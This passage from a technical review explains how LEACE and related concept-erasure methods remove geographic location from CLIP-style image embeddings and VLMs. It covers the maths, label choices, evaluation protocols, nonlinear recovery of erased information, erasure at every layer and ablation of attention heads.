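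Belrose and colleagues prove that when every country has the same average embedding, no linear model can predict the country better than a constant guess. A linear model's average output for Brazilian photos is its output for the average Brazilian embedding. If the loss is convex, as squared error and the usual classification loss are, the average loss over those photos can't be lower than the loss at that average output. Since the average output is the same for every country, giving it as the answer for every photo would do at least as well as the model.

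The guarantee for coordinates is narrower, because it covers only probes that minimise squared error. A linear classifier may still tell the northern hemisphere from the southern after an eraser has reduced the representation's covariance with latitude to 0. Neither guarantee covers nonlinear models, which can still recover the concept, as *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) points out.

### Whitening, projection and unwhitening

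The LEACE formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where x is the embedding of one photo and μ is the average embedding. W whitens the data, P picks out the part related to the label, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from the original embedding.

Whitening rescales the data so that it has the same variance in every direction and no correlations. In the example, signage and vegetation tend to rise together, so a plot of the photos forms an ellipse. Its long axis follows the sum of the two features and its short axis follows their difference. Dividing each by its standard deviation turns the ellipse into a circle, with the new coordinates

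a = (x₁ + x₂)/√3 and b = x₁ − x₂

Both have a variance of 1 and they don't correlate with each other. (LEACE also rotates the axes back to their original orientation, which makes no difference to the outcome.)

The projection step finds the direction along which the features covary with longitude. The covariance with longitude is 1.2/√3 ≈ 0.69 for a and 0.4 for b, so the direction is (0.69, 0.4), or (0.87, 0.5) after scaling to length 1. The coordinate along it, t = 0.87a + 0.5b, equals x₁, the signage feature. LEACE removes t and keeps the perpendicular coordinate, s = (2x₂ − x₁)/√3, which has no covariance with longitude.

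Unwhitening translates this back into signage and vegetation. Signage is t itself, and vegetation is 0.5t + 0.87s. Without t, signage becomes 0 and vegetation becomes 0.87s, so LEACE maps

(x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂ − 0.5x₁)

Vegetation's covariance with longitude is now 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0, and a new linear probe scores 0.

Put more simply, this calculation fits the best linear probe, uses the probe's output to predict each number in the embedding, and keeps only the part that the output fails to predict. Here the output is 0.8x₁, which predicts signage completely and predicts half a unit of vegetation for each unit of signage.

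The edit removes more than longitude. A linear model recovers the original vegetation feature from the edited embedding with an R² of 0.75, down from 1 before the edit. The edit removes signage entirely, although 36% of its variance had no linear relation to longitude.

Some of that loss is avoidable when the operator knows where each photo was taken. Belrose and colleagues also derive an "oracle" version, which subtracts the part of each number that the true label predicts. In the example, it subtracts 0.8z from signage and 0.4z from vegetation. A linear model could still recover signage with an R² of 0.36. The owner of a database of GPS-tagged photos could use this version, but it would not work for an encoder that receives new photos from unknown places.

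### Why the change is minimal, and when that matters

Whitened coordinates make it easy to see that no other linear edit makes a smaller change. Each original number is a weighted sum of t and s, with weights of 1 and 0 for signage and 0.5 and 0.87 for vegetation. An edit changes these weights. Since t and s are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1, the mean squared change in a number is the sum of the squared changes in its weights.

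Zero covariance with longitude requires a weight of 0 on t. Setting it to 0 adds 1² = 1 to the size of the edit for signage and 0.5² = 0.25 for vegetation. The weights on s don't need to change, so the smallest edit leaves them alone and has a total size of 1.25. The argument applies to each number separately, so LEACE is also the smallest edit if some numbers matter more than others.

A plain orthogonal projection skips the whitening and removes the direction (0.8, 0.4) from the original embedding. The result, (0.2x₁ − 0.4x₂, 0.8x₂ − 0.4x₁), also has zero covariance with longitude, but the mean squared change is 1.4. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) show in *MidSteer* that a common way of suppressing a concept in generative models is this kind of edit, which projects out the difference between the averages with and without the concept. This edit matches LEACE only if the features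 are already centred and whitened, which is not generally true of an encoder's embeddings.

The difference between 1.25 and 1.4 doesn't matter to anyone who trains a new linear model on the edited embeddings. Both numbers in the orthogonal version are multiples of x₂ − 0.5x₁, the one quantity LEACE keeps, so the two versions contain the same information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about LEACE and a related eraser for yes-or-no labels. Linear models retrained on embeddings edited by either eraser give identical predictions, as long as training doesn't penalize large weights.

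The smaller change does matter for programs built for the original embeddings, such as an image search that compares them with CLIP's text vectors, or a VLM trained on the unedited encoder. Belrose and colleagues measured this effect in language models by erasing part-of-speech information at every layer. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's prediction error rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection fitted to the same labels. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for location in a VLM.

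### What should count as location?

LEACE removes at most as many directions as there are linearly independent label columns. The table compares possible labels for a 768-dimensional embedding.

| Labels | Directions removed, at most | What linear models may still read |
|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | 2 | Distance from the equator, many countries |
| Point on the globe in three coordinates | 3 | Distance from the equator, many countries |
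| Eight world regions | 7 | Countries within a region |
| 211 countries | 210 | Places within a country |
| 1,000 grid cells | 768 | Nothing, about location or anything else |

**Coordinates.** Latitude and longitude are the easiest labels to obtain, but erasing them leaves the most geographic information behind. Suppose a third of the photos come from 50° north, a third from the equator and a third from 50° south, and one number in the embedding is 1 for tropical vegetation and 0 otherwise. The average latitude is 0 both for photos with tropical vegetation and for photos without it. The number therefore has zero covariance with latitude, so LEACE doesn't need to change it, even though it perfectly predicts distance from the equator.

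The result also depends on the sample. If all the photos came from the northern hemisphere, latitude and distance from the equator would be equal, and an eraser fitted to the same labels would remove the tropical feature.

Raw longitude is also flawed because it jumps from 180° to −180° at the date line. Fiji, at about 178° east, is just over 1,000 km from Samoa, at about 172° west, but their longitudes differ by about 350 degrees. A house style common to both would be associated with both the highest and the lowest longitudes. These associations would largely cancel, so LEACE could leave the feature in place.

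The usual remedy is to describe each place as a point on a sphere, with the three coordinates

(cos φ cos λ, cos φ sin λ, sin φ)

where φ is latitude and λ is longitude. Fiji and Samoa then have similar labels. This doesn't solve the problem with the equator, because the third coordinate treats north and south as opposites, just as latitude does. Adding the squares and products of the three coordinates would solve it. There are six of these, but the squares always add up to 1, so they contribute only five independent columns and the total rises to eight.

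Even eight directions are few for an encoder that distinguishes dozens of countries. After the eraser removes them, the average representations of photos from India and Kazakhstan may still differ in any of the other 760 directions. A coordinate probe would score 0, but a country classifier might do almost as well as before.

**Countries.** Labeling photos by 211 countries gives 210 independent columns, since a photo that belongs to none of the first 210 must belong to the last. LEACE could therefore remove up to 27% of the dimensions. Differences within a country can survive, because LEACE makes the average representation the same for every country, but the averages for Florida and Maine can still differ.

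Erasing country labels also partly removes linear information about coordinates. Once every country has the same average embedding, any linear prediction of latitude has the same average in each country, so it can track only the variation in latitude within countries. Its R² on the fitting photos can't exceed the share of the variance in latitude that lies within countries. This limit is low for a worldwide collection with similar numbers of photos from each country, but it gives no protection for a collection of American photos, because all the variance lies within one country. Erasing coordinates sets no comparable limit on a country classifier.

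Linear erasure also removes anything that differs between countries on average, which could include scripts, flags, clothing and types of landscape. Even a weak link to the labels can be enough for a feature to be removed. In *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*, Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) built an artificial embedding with four features and erased four related measurements from it. Two of the features had a correlation of only 0.3 with their measurements, but exact erasure still removed them completely because there were as many independent measurements as features.

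They propose removing only the directions whose correlation with the labels exceeds a chosen threshold, which kept both weakly related features. They wanted to audit medical models, not to hide anything. With this change, the method no longer guarantees that a linear probe will fail. For location, it might keep features such as flowers, which are only loosely tied to a country, but leave a faint signal.

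A grid of 1,000 cells has 999 independent label columns, more than the embedding's 768 dimensions, so making the average embedding the same in all 1,000 cells would generally require LEACE to replace every embedding with the overall average. Linear erasure therefore can't protect location at the level of cities or streets worldwide by giving every small area its own label.

The choice of location labels should depend on the purpose of the erasure. Making an animal classifier work equally well in Africa and America requires only two labels and removes one direction from the representation. The owner of a shared photo database has more to hide and could combine the 211 countries with the three coordinates of a point on the globe, which would remove at most 213 directions. In either case, a probe for the labels used in the erasure will score about 0 if the eraser was fitted well, so a fair evaluation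 also probes for other kinds of location label.

### Fitting and testing an eraser

The photos used to fit LEACE should be balanced by subject as well as by place. If most of the beaches in the sample are Brazilian and most of the castles are German, "beach" and "castle" will covary with the country labels, and LEACE will remove them too. Adding more photos doesn't help if the imbalance stays the same. A proof by He and colleagues shows that when a yes-or-no attribute is associated with the task users care about, exact linear erasure must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute readable among examples with the same task label. Some variants of LEACE, including one proposed by Holstege and colleagues, protect a chosen task.

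The guarantee holds only for the photos used in the fitting, so the number of photos matters. He and colleagues show that the squared error remaining on new photos is roughly proportional to d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting photos. For 768 dimensions, this ratio is 0.19 with 4,000 photos, about as many as Locatelli and colleagues used to train each probe, and 0.008 with 100,000. A sample large enough to find the location signal may therefore be too small to erase it cleanly.

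Whitening is also unstable when there are few photos per dimension. Tello Ayala and colleagues stabilize it by adding a small constant to the variances. The same change to LEACE would keep the covariance at exactly 0 on the fitting photos, since any invertible W gives that result, and would only make the edit slightly larger than the minimum.

Testing the eraser requires three separate sets of photos. He and colleagues fitted the eraser on one set of people or patients, trained new classifiers to recover the attribute on a second, and tested those classifiers on a third. For geography, the sets should come from separate areas, for the same reason that Zhang and colleagues kept neighbouring solar farms together. With country labels, each country would have to contribute areas to all three sets, because LEACE can't equalise the average of a country absent from the data it was fitted on. Leaving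 out whole countries would be a harder test of whether the erasure extends beyond its labels.

Testing the erasure requires a new probe, because one trained beforehand may fail just because the embedding has changed, while a new one can be fitted to the information that remains. Training and scoring the new probe on the photos used to fit the eraser doesn't test the erasure either, because the formula ensures that the probe can only make a constant prediction on them.

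A comparison with random erasure shows how much of the effect is due to the loss of location. If LEACE removes 210 directions, the evaluator also removes 210 random directions from the original embedding and repeats every test. In Belrose and colleagues' LLaMA experiment, random erasure of equal rank left the error at 0.69 bits per byte, so the rise to 1.73 was due to the particular directions LEACE removed.

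Erasures of equal rank can change the embedding by different amounts. The directions related to location may have much more variance than random ones, in which case removing them disturbs the embedding more. A stricter control would shuffle the locations among the photos and fit LEACE to the shuffled labels. This keeps the method and the number of removed directions the same but makes the labels unrelated to the photos.

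The evaluator must also test the vector that other programs will receive. He and colleagues edited CLIP's summary token before the final layer, which maps it into the space shared with text. That layer is linear, so it can't bring back a covariance that is already 0. But programs that compare images with text usually then scale each vector to length 1, which is a nonlinear step. If the edited vectors tend to be longer for some countries than for others, this scaling can make location readable again.

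A VLM that uses patch tokens needs an eraser for those tokens too. If there are erasers at several layers, each has to be fitted with the earlier ones in place, because every edit changes the input to later layers. Belrose and colleagues used this procedure in language models, but at some layers the edited vectors grew until the computation failed. They solved this by mixing LEACE with an orthogonal projection, which never lengthens a vector.

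### What researchers have erased from images with LEACE

Published studies have used LEACE to erase concepts other than location from image embeddings. The study by He and colleagues used the most closely matching models, applying LEACE to frozen 768-dimensional embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder. They erased yes-or-no face attributes, testing 85 pairs of one attribute to hide and one to keep. They also erased the presence of a chest tube from hospital X-ray embeddings produced by one general-purpose encoder and two medical ones. Each of these erasures removes at most one direction, so they provide little evidence about what happens when an operator removes 210 directions.

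Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, used erasure to find which concepts a classifier relies on. Their vocabulary had 150 to 300 concepts, including harbour, forest and countryside. To explain why a model labels a photo "ship", their program erases sets of concepts from the photo's embedding and checks whether the label changes. One kind of explanation is a smallest set of concepts whose erasure changes the label. Another is a smallest set that is enough to keep the label when the program erases all the others. For some ship photos, "harbour" alone was enough, which suggests that the model relied partly on the surroundings.

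The paper's experiments applied LEACE and two other erasers to CLIP and two older image networks, ResNet18 and VGG19. LEACE was poorly suited to the search over combinations of concepts, because each combination needs a new matrix calculation. With a limit of ten hours per run, it produced no explanations of the second kind in the paper's main results. It was also fitted on only 500 images. CLIP's embeddings have at least 512 dimensions, so the ratio of dimensions to images (d/n) was above 1, and the erasure may not have carried over well to other images.

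Harbours and forests are kinds of place, not locations, but the same test would work with countries. If erasing "Brazil" changed a classifier's output and erasing a random direction did not, that would be evidence that the classifier depends on the country, which a probe alone can't provide.

Kim and colleagues did roughly the reverse of erasing geography. They worked with place-recognition systems, which robots use to match what they see to earlier photos of the same spot, and erased information about conditions such as night or winter while trying to keep information about the place. In one test, the systems had to match daytime photos from a drive through Oxford with night-time photos of the same places. To make this harder, the researchers added daytime photos of other places, which look more like the original daytime photos than the correct night-time matches do.

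The AnyLoc system ranked the right place first for only 4.1% of the photos. This rose to 39.6% after LEACE and 40.7% after 35 rounds of INLP. Without the added daytime photos, its accuracy was 96.0% before LEACE and 96.8% afterwards, so the erasure did not damage its ability to recognise places. The gain was much smaller for systems that were already accurate despite the change of light. BoQ, for example, went from 84.9% to 85.2%.

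The researchers fitted the erasers on one connected area containing 10% of the daytime photos and tested them on the rest of the route. The difference between day and night that LEACE learned on some streets evidently carried over to others. That is encouraging for erasing geography, but day and night are only two classes and affect the whole image in much the same way everywhere, while the signs of being in Brazil vary far more from one photo to the next.

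Their paper also describes a practical difference between the two methods for image search. With INLP, editing the stored vectors is enough, because an orthogonal projection gives the same ranking whether or not the search also edits the query. LEACE doesn't guarantee this, so an operator who used it to erase location from a photo database might have to edit each incoming query too, including text queries if the database uses CLIP.

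## Can location still be recovered after linear erasure?

A probe score of 0 after erasure shows that a linear model can't predict location from one vector at one point in the network. That vector may still encode location in a form that only a nonlinear model can use. If the eraser is inside the encoder, later layers may recover the location. A VLM may also rely on patch tokens that never passed through the eraser. Some evidence supports all three possibilities, but most of it comes from work on text and galaxies, not photos with known locations.

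### Equal averages, different patterns

LEACE gives every region the same average embedding, but the embeddings around that average can still form different patterns. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, x₁ for the strength of the sunlight and x₂ for the yellowness of the leaves, both measured relative to the yearly average. In a region with four seasons, the sunlight is strongest in July and the leaves are yellowest in October, so the photos fall on four points:

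January (−1, 0), April (0, −1), July (1, 0), October (0, 1)

In a tropical region where little changes during the year, every photo falls on (0, 0). Half of the photos come from each region, and the seasonal ones are spread evenly over the four months.

The seasonal and tropical photos both average (0, 0), so neither x₁ nor x₂ covaries with the region and LEACE changes nothing. A linear classifier trained in the usual way learns weights of 0 and gives every photo the same probability. But a circle of radius 0.5 around the origin separates the two regions, because x₁² + x₂² is 1 for every seasonal photo and 0 for every tropical one. A small neural network could easily learn this rule.

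Even a straight line can do better than chance here. The line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 separates the July and October photos from the others, which classifies 75% of the photos correctly. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which concerns average loss, not accuracy. Ordinary training wouldn't find this line, but an attacker who searched directly for the most accurate one could.

Erased information can also be recovered from real embeddings. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tested LEACE on the gender of people described in 399,423 short biographies, using 768-dimensional embeddings from BERT. A small neural network trained on the erased embeddings still identified the gender correctly 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.4% before erasure and 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. Belrose and colleagues had found that LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to chance on the same kind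 of embeddings.

A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the leak, because the training set contained about 260,000 biographies and the ratio of dimensions to examples (d/n) was 0.003. The paper's other two datasets gave similar results. After LEACE, the network's accuracy fell from 100% to 96.3% for male- and female-associated words and from 88.0% to 84.5% for tweets in African-American or Standard American English, where chance was 50% for both datasets.

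### Matching whole distributions

The same paper introduces LEOPARD, a method that tries to make the groups' embeddings indistinguishable instead of only equalising their averages. It learns an orthogonal projection that keeps a chosen number of dimensions. To score a projection, the program measures the similarity of two projected embeddings as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ sets the scale. The similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. For groups A and B, the score is

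(average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

The score is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and positive otherwise. For the seasonal and tropical photos, with σ = 1, it is 0.47 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.25. Training adjusts the projection to lower the score.

Keeping only x₁ would lower the score to about 0.09, because the April and October photos would then look tropical. The January and July photos would still stand out, so a neural network could sort 75% of the photos correctly. LEOPARD would have to discard x₁ too to remove the rest of the leak, leaving nothing.

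On real data, LEOPARD worked better when an orthogonal version of LEACE first removed the linear signal. The table shows the results for the biographies. The last column gives a neural network's accuracy at predicting which of 28 occupations the person has from the same embeddings.

| Eraser | Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% |
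| LEACE | 767 | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | 759 | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 593 | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Chance | – | 53.5% | 33.5% |

LEACE removed one dimension, but reducing a neural network's accuracy at predicting gender to within 2.4 percentage points of chance required removing 618. Some of the loss in occupation accuracy would occur with any method of erasing gender, because some occupations have far more women than others, so gender helps predict occupation.

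FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that train a neural network to spread out the embeddings within each group. They kept far more dimensions than LEOPARD but lost more information about occupation, so the number of dimensions kept is a poor measure of damage when the eraser is nonlinear. They did better on the tweets, where both reduced dialect accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. LEOPARD's closest result, with 15 of 300 dimensions, was 57.2% for dialect and 70.2% for sentiment.

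Applying LEOPARD to countries would be much harder than applying it to two genders. Its training score adds up the differences between every pair of groups, and 211 countries make 22,155 pairs. The biography experiment used batches of 8,192 examples, which would contain about 39 photos per country if the countries were balanced. Small batches weaken the erasure. With 150 dimensions kept, cutting the batch size from 8,192 to 512 raised the network's accuracy at predicting gender from 55.9% to 63.8%. LEOPARD also can't use coordinates as labels, because it needs separate groups. The paper recommends FaRM or KRaM for continuous properties.

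Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear model from recovering the erased information without destroying other information, unless its designer knows in detail how the data arose. They note that erasers based on one kernel (a function that measures similarity, like the one LEOPARD uses) have not generalised well to other kernels.

Attackers could find a photo's street from CLIP's frozen embeddings by searching for the most similar photo with a known location. This search is nonlinear, so linear erasure may not stop it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* measured how well erasure preserves similarity by comparing the half of the dataset nearest to each word before and after. The overlap was 94% with LEACE and 76% with LEOPARD at 125 of 300 dimensions, compared with 50% for random embeddings. The paper treats a high overlap as a benefit, but in a photo database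 it may also mean that the search still finds the location. However, an attacker needs only the closest few photos, and the overlap across half the dataset may not show whether those stay the same.

### What probes on intact encoders leave open

Locatelli and colleagues found that small neural networks predicted location hardly better than linear probes did. However, they tested intact encoders, where nonlinear information about location can be redundant with the linear signal. Their result therefore doesn't establish that the encoders contain little nonlinear information about location, or that LEACE would be enough to erase it.

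Suppose one number in an embedding equals a photo's longitude, and a nonlinear model could also predict the longitude from several others. Before erasure, a linear probe scores 1 and a neural network can't improve on it. After LEACE removes that number, the linear probe scores 0, but the network can use the others and may still score close to 1. In the biographies, too, the network reached almost the same accuracy after LEACE as before.

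These networks may also have had too few training examples to learn a complicated pattern. The network that recovered gender had 65 times as many.

The leak could be smaller for location than for gender, because gender is almost perfectly predictable from the biographies, while even CLIP-large's location probe for landmarks had an R² of only 0.72. To test this, one could apply LEACE to CLIP embeddings of photos with known locations, train linear and nonlinear probes on the edited embeddings, and compare each with the same kind of probe trained on the unedited ones. The experiment would take fairly little compute, but nobody seems to have published it.

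### When later layers rebuild what was erased

The clearest evidence that a network can undo an erasure comes from astronomy. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) examined AION-1, a transformer trained on more than 200 million observations of the sky. For each galaxy, the model received nine numerical measurements and an image divided into 576 patches, and it passed the resulting 585 tokens through 12 blocks. Each block has an attention sub-layer, in which the tokens exchange information, followed by a small neural network that processes each token separately.

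The researchers erased each galaxy's spatial extent, measured by how much of its light fell outside a small central circle. They fitted LEACE to the average of the tokens at the end of block 1, applied it to every token there, and ran the other 11 blocks as usual. They then trained new probes on the average token at each later stage, using 54,204 galaxies for training and another 13,551 for testing. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an eraser fitted to shuffled labels. The table gives the R² for spatial extent.

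| Stage | No erasure | LEACE | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Block 1, after attention | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| End of block 1, after the eraser | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 |
| Block 2, after attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.932 |

The erasure worked as intended at the end of block 1, but after one more attention sub-layer, a linear probe could predict spatial extent almost as well as it could without the erasure.

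One possible explanation is that the way the researchers fitted the eraser guaranteed erasure only in the average of the tokens, not in each token. Suppose a galaxy has size s, and after erasure a central patch contains the value s and an outer patch contains −s. Their average is 0 for every galaxy, so a probe on the average can't recover the size. But an attention head that gives the central patch three quarters of the weight and the outer patch one quarter gets 0.75s − 0.25s = 0.5s, which reveals the size.

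The encoder may also have computed the galaxy's size again after the erasure. A single attention sub-layer in block 1 had raised the R² from 0.577 to 0.892, so the encoder can evidently extract most of this information in one step. LEACE removed the result of that step along one direction but left most of the information in the patches, which block 2 could have used to recompute the size. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know whether the encoder recomputes the erased information or forms a different representation of the same property.

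The erasure still reduced how well probes could predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance. At the end of the encoder, the R² was 0.918 without erasure, 0.908 with the shuffled control and 0.865 with LEACE. The recovered information about size therefore did not fully replace the original. An operator who wants a classifier to rely less on region might welcome a similar effect, but it wouldn't help someone trying to hide a location, because the probe could still recover the erased property.

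It is hard to say how much of this carries over to location in CLIP. A galaxy's size is directly visible in the pattern of bright patches, while recognising a country may take many layers of processing. Also, when an eraser is applied to CLIP's final summary token, there are no later encoder layers to rebuild the erased information. The astronomy result is more relevant to erasers placed inside the encoder, and to VLMs, where a language model comes after the eraser.

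Probes on intact models suggest some risk that location could be recovered, whether it is erased early in the vision encoder or just before the language model. Locatelli and colleagues found that location was easier to predict from deeper layers of vision-only encoders such as DINOv2, so an early eraser would act before the encoder had extracted much of the information. In LLaVA-1.5, the probes' R² rose through the layers of the language model when the prompt asked for the coordinates. Those layers can evidently gather location from the image tokens, but the experiment doesn't show whether they could do so after an erasure.

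### Erasing at every layer

Belrose and colleagues propose concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer. The procedure fits LEACE to the first layer's input and edits it, runs the edited vectors through that layer, fits a second eraser to the output, and repeats this through the remaining layers.

The procedure needs a lot of storage or computation. The researchers fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens of text, and saving the intermediate vectors took up to 500 GB. Recomputing the vectors avoids this storage, but computation then grows with the square of the number of layers.

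Scrubbing would stop a linear signal from passing from one block to the next, but the encoder might still use the concept within a block. In the astronomy model, spatial extent was readable again before the end of block 2, so an eraser at the end of that block would not have kept it from the small neural network inside the block. Extra erasers between the sub-layers would fix this, but they would not block a nonlinear signal, because LEACE doesn't remove it no matter how many times it is applied.

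Belrose and colleagues applied their erasers to each block's input just after normalisation, a step that rescales the vector. In most current transformers, the unnormalised vector also bypasses the block, and the model adds the block's output to it. A version for image encoders would therefore need another eraser on the final vector, which could otherwise contain location information carried along this bypass.

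Scrubbing can severely damage a model. When Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven models, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was the least affected, and its prediction error still more than doubled. The error rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte in the 13-billion-parameter version and from 0.62 to 1.96 in the 30-billion-parameter version. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, another family of language models, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20. That is worse than the 2.66 that a predictor would score on Pythia's test text if it knew only how common each token is and ignored the context.

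These figures don't predict how much erasing geography would degrade an image encoder's performance. Grammar is central to predicting text, while an image encoder can perform many of its tasks without country information. On the other hand, erasing country labels could remove many more directions at every layer than erasing parts of speech.

Belrose and colleagues found much less damage when they erased part-of-speech information at one layer of BERT at a time. The effect was mild up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11. BERT may not have needed the information at the earlier layers, or its later layers may have rebuilt it, as AION-1's did with spatial extent. A small effect from erasing a concept at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

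### Location in the patch tokens

VLMs such as LLaVA-1.5 take CLIP's patch tokens as input, so applying an eraser to CLIP's final summary token doesn't affect these models. Whether this matters for privacy depends on how much location information the patch tokens contain.

Locatelli and colleagues tested this with a pooled-token probe. For each dimension of the token vectors, they took the highest and lowest values across all of an image's tokens. They joined these into one vector twice as long as the original and fitted a ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude from it. In the vision-only encoders, this probe had a lower R² than the one using the summary token. They concluded that the summary token is an adequate basis for their probes.

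A lower score doesn't mean that the patches contain less information. Taking the highest and lowest values discards everything in between, and also which values occurred in the same patch. A Portuguese shop sign and a palm tree might together indicate Brazil, but the pooled vector doesn't record which features came from the sign and which from the tree. The probe also had twice as many weights to learn from the same few thousand photos. And the comparison covers intact encoders, so it can't show what the patches would reveal after location is erased from the summary token.

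There is better evidence that patch tokens contain location information. Stevens and colleagues found the Brazil feature in CLIP's patch vectors. LLaVA-1.5 provides indirect evidence, since the location signal grows stronger in its language model's later layers and some of that information must have come from the patch tokens. However, the language model may supply part of the interpretation itself.

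If an operator applies the same eraser to every patch token, individual patches may still reveal location. The covariance between the labels and the tokens, pooled over all positions, equals the covariance between the labels and the average token. A shared eraser therefore guarantees only that the average token has no linear location signal, even if the operator fits the eraser on individual patches. For example, if the sky at the top of a photo and the ground at the bottom indicate the country in opposite ways, the two signals can cancel in the average and survive the erasure.

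Fitting a separate eraser for each position would solve this for linear models. Once every number at every position has zero covariance with the labels, a linear model can't predict them even if it uses all the tokens. This would take several hundred erasers, and small fitting errors could add up when a probe combines so many tokens. It would also leave the nonlinear signal that attention might use. No one appears to have tested either kind of patch eraser on location.

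### What a claim of erasure has to specify

A claim that an encoder no longer contains location is too broad to test. In the astronomy experiment, for example, a linear probe could not predict spatial extent from the average token at the end of block 1, but it could one sub-layer later. A claim about geography should therefore specify the layer, the tokens, and whether the test came before or after any rescaling of the vectors. For a VLM, the evaluator should also test the tokens that enter the language model, as well as the later layers, while prompting the model for the photo's location.

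The kind of probe and the amount of training data matter just as much. Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a galaxy's dust from the output of one attention head and got an R² of 0.397, compared with 0.264 for a linear probe. Using only the linear probe would have underestimated the signal even before any erasure. A reasonable minimum test for geography would include a linear probe, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour search over photos with known locations, with results for several training-set sizes.

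Training probes on different amounts of data shows whether erasure has made location harder to learn, even if a probe with plenty of data can still recover it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* used description length, which measures how much effort a probe needs to learn a concept, for a similar purpose. For gender in the biographies, LEACE raised the description length from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits, although the probe's final accuracy hardly changed. With LEOPARD at 150 dimensions, it was 192.2 kilobits.

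A test report should also give the labels used to fit the eraser and those used to check it, because location can remain readable at a finer level than the eraser's labels. It should include errors in kilometres and separate scores for each continent.

Tests on areas left out of both the eraser's and the probe's training data also need a comparison with the unedited embeddings. Suppose both are trained without photos from Kenya, and the probe can't locate Kenyan photos after erasure. If it couldn't locate them before erasure either, the result provides no evidence about the eraser. If its R² on those photos fell from 0.5 to 0, the eraser removed a linear signal that extended to a country outside the training data.

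## Can location be removed by changing the encoder itself?

Linear erasure edits vectors that an encoder has already produced. A nonlinear model may still recover location from the edited vectors, and a VLM may use patch tokens that the eraser never touched. Changing the encoder could in principle solve both problems, because every token would come from the changed network. Researchers have used this approach to stop CLIP-style encoders from recognizing particular image classes and objects, and from relying on backgrounds. In the experiment closest to geography, researchers disabled the parts of CLIP that respond to places. This made CLIP better at classifying birds, but they did not check whether a probe could still predict location.

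### Which parts of CLIP respond to places?

Each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to a running total, so the final summary token is a sum of contributions from all the layers. Each attention sub-layer's contribution is in turn a sum over several attention heads, which gather information from the patches in different ways. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) used this structure to work out what each head adds to CLIP's embedding.

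The first step was mean ablation, which replaces a part's contribution with its average over many photos. The part then adds the same vector to every embedding, so it no longer helps to tell photos apart. In an openly trained version of CLIP-large, ablating all the small neural networks between the attention sub-layers lowered accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photos, only slightly, from 75.3% to 74.1%. Ablating the early attention sub-layers also made little difference. Most of what the embedding contains therefore comes directly from the 64 heads in the last four attention sub-layers.

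To label these heads, the researchers used CLIP's text network to turn 3,498 short image descriptions, most of them written by ChatGPT, into vectors. For each head, a program picks the description whose vector captures the most variation in the head's output across photos. It then removes that vector's direction from the output and repeats the search.

The top five descriptions for head 11 of layer 21 mention the Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and Seoul. All five descriptions for head 1 of the same layer, and all five for head 13 of layer 22, also mention places. Other heads specialise in colours, letters of the alphabet or the number of people in a photo.

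Location also appears outside these few heads. In layers 20 to 22, at least 20 of the 48 heads have a named place among their top five descriptions, often alongside unrelated things. For head 7 of layer 21, the five are a pin, a thimble, a bookmark, Rwanda and a pen. Some of these labels may be accidents, since the program has to choose from a fixed list. Still, they suggest that silencing only the specialised heads would leave location information in the others.

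### Silencing the place heads

The researchers tested the effect of removing heads on Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds placed on land or water backgrounds. CLIP often mistakes a landbird for a waterbird when the background is water. The researchers read the descriptions of every head and mean-ablated all those concerned with geographic location or the kind of place in the image. With no further training, CLIP-large's accuracy changed as follows.

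| Bird and background | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

Some of this gain might come from removing heads, regardless of which ones. As a control, the researchers ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result, which was 57.7% for the worst group. The place heads clearly mattered more in this model. The effect was smaller in the other two models. In a smaller CLIP, ablating the place heads raised the worst-group result from 45.6% to 57.5%, compared with 52.3% for the best random ablation. In a larger CLIP, it raised the result from 37.2% to 43.3%, compared with 37.0% for the best random ablation.

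It is hard to draw conclusions about geography from this experiment. The backgrounds in Waterbirds are scenes such as lakes and forests, which exist in many countries. The researchers ablated the scene heads and the geographic heads together, so the gain may be due entirely to ablating the scene heads. They also trained no location probe afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how much geographic information was left.

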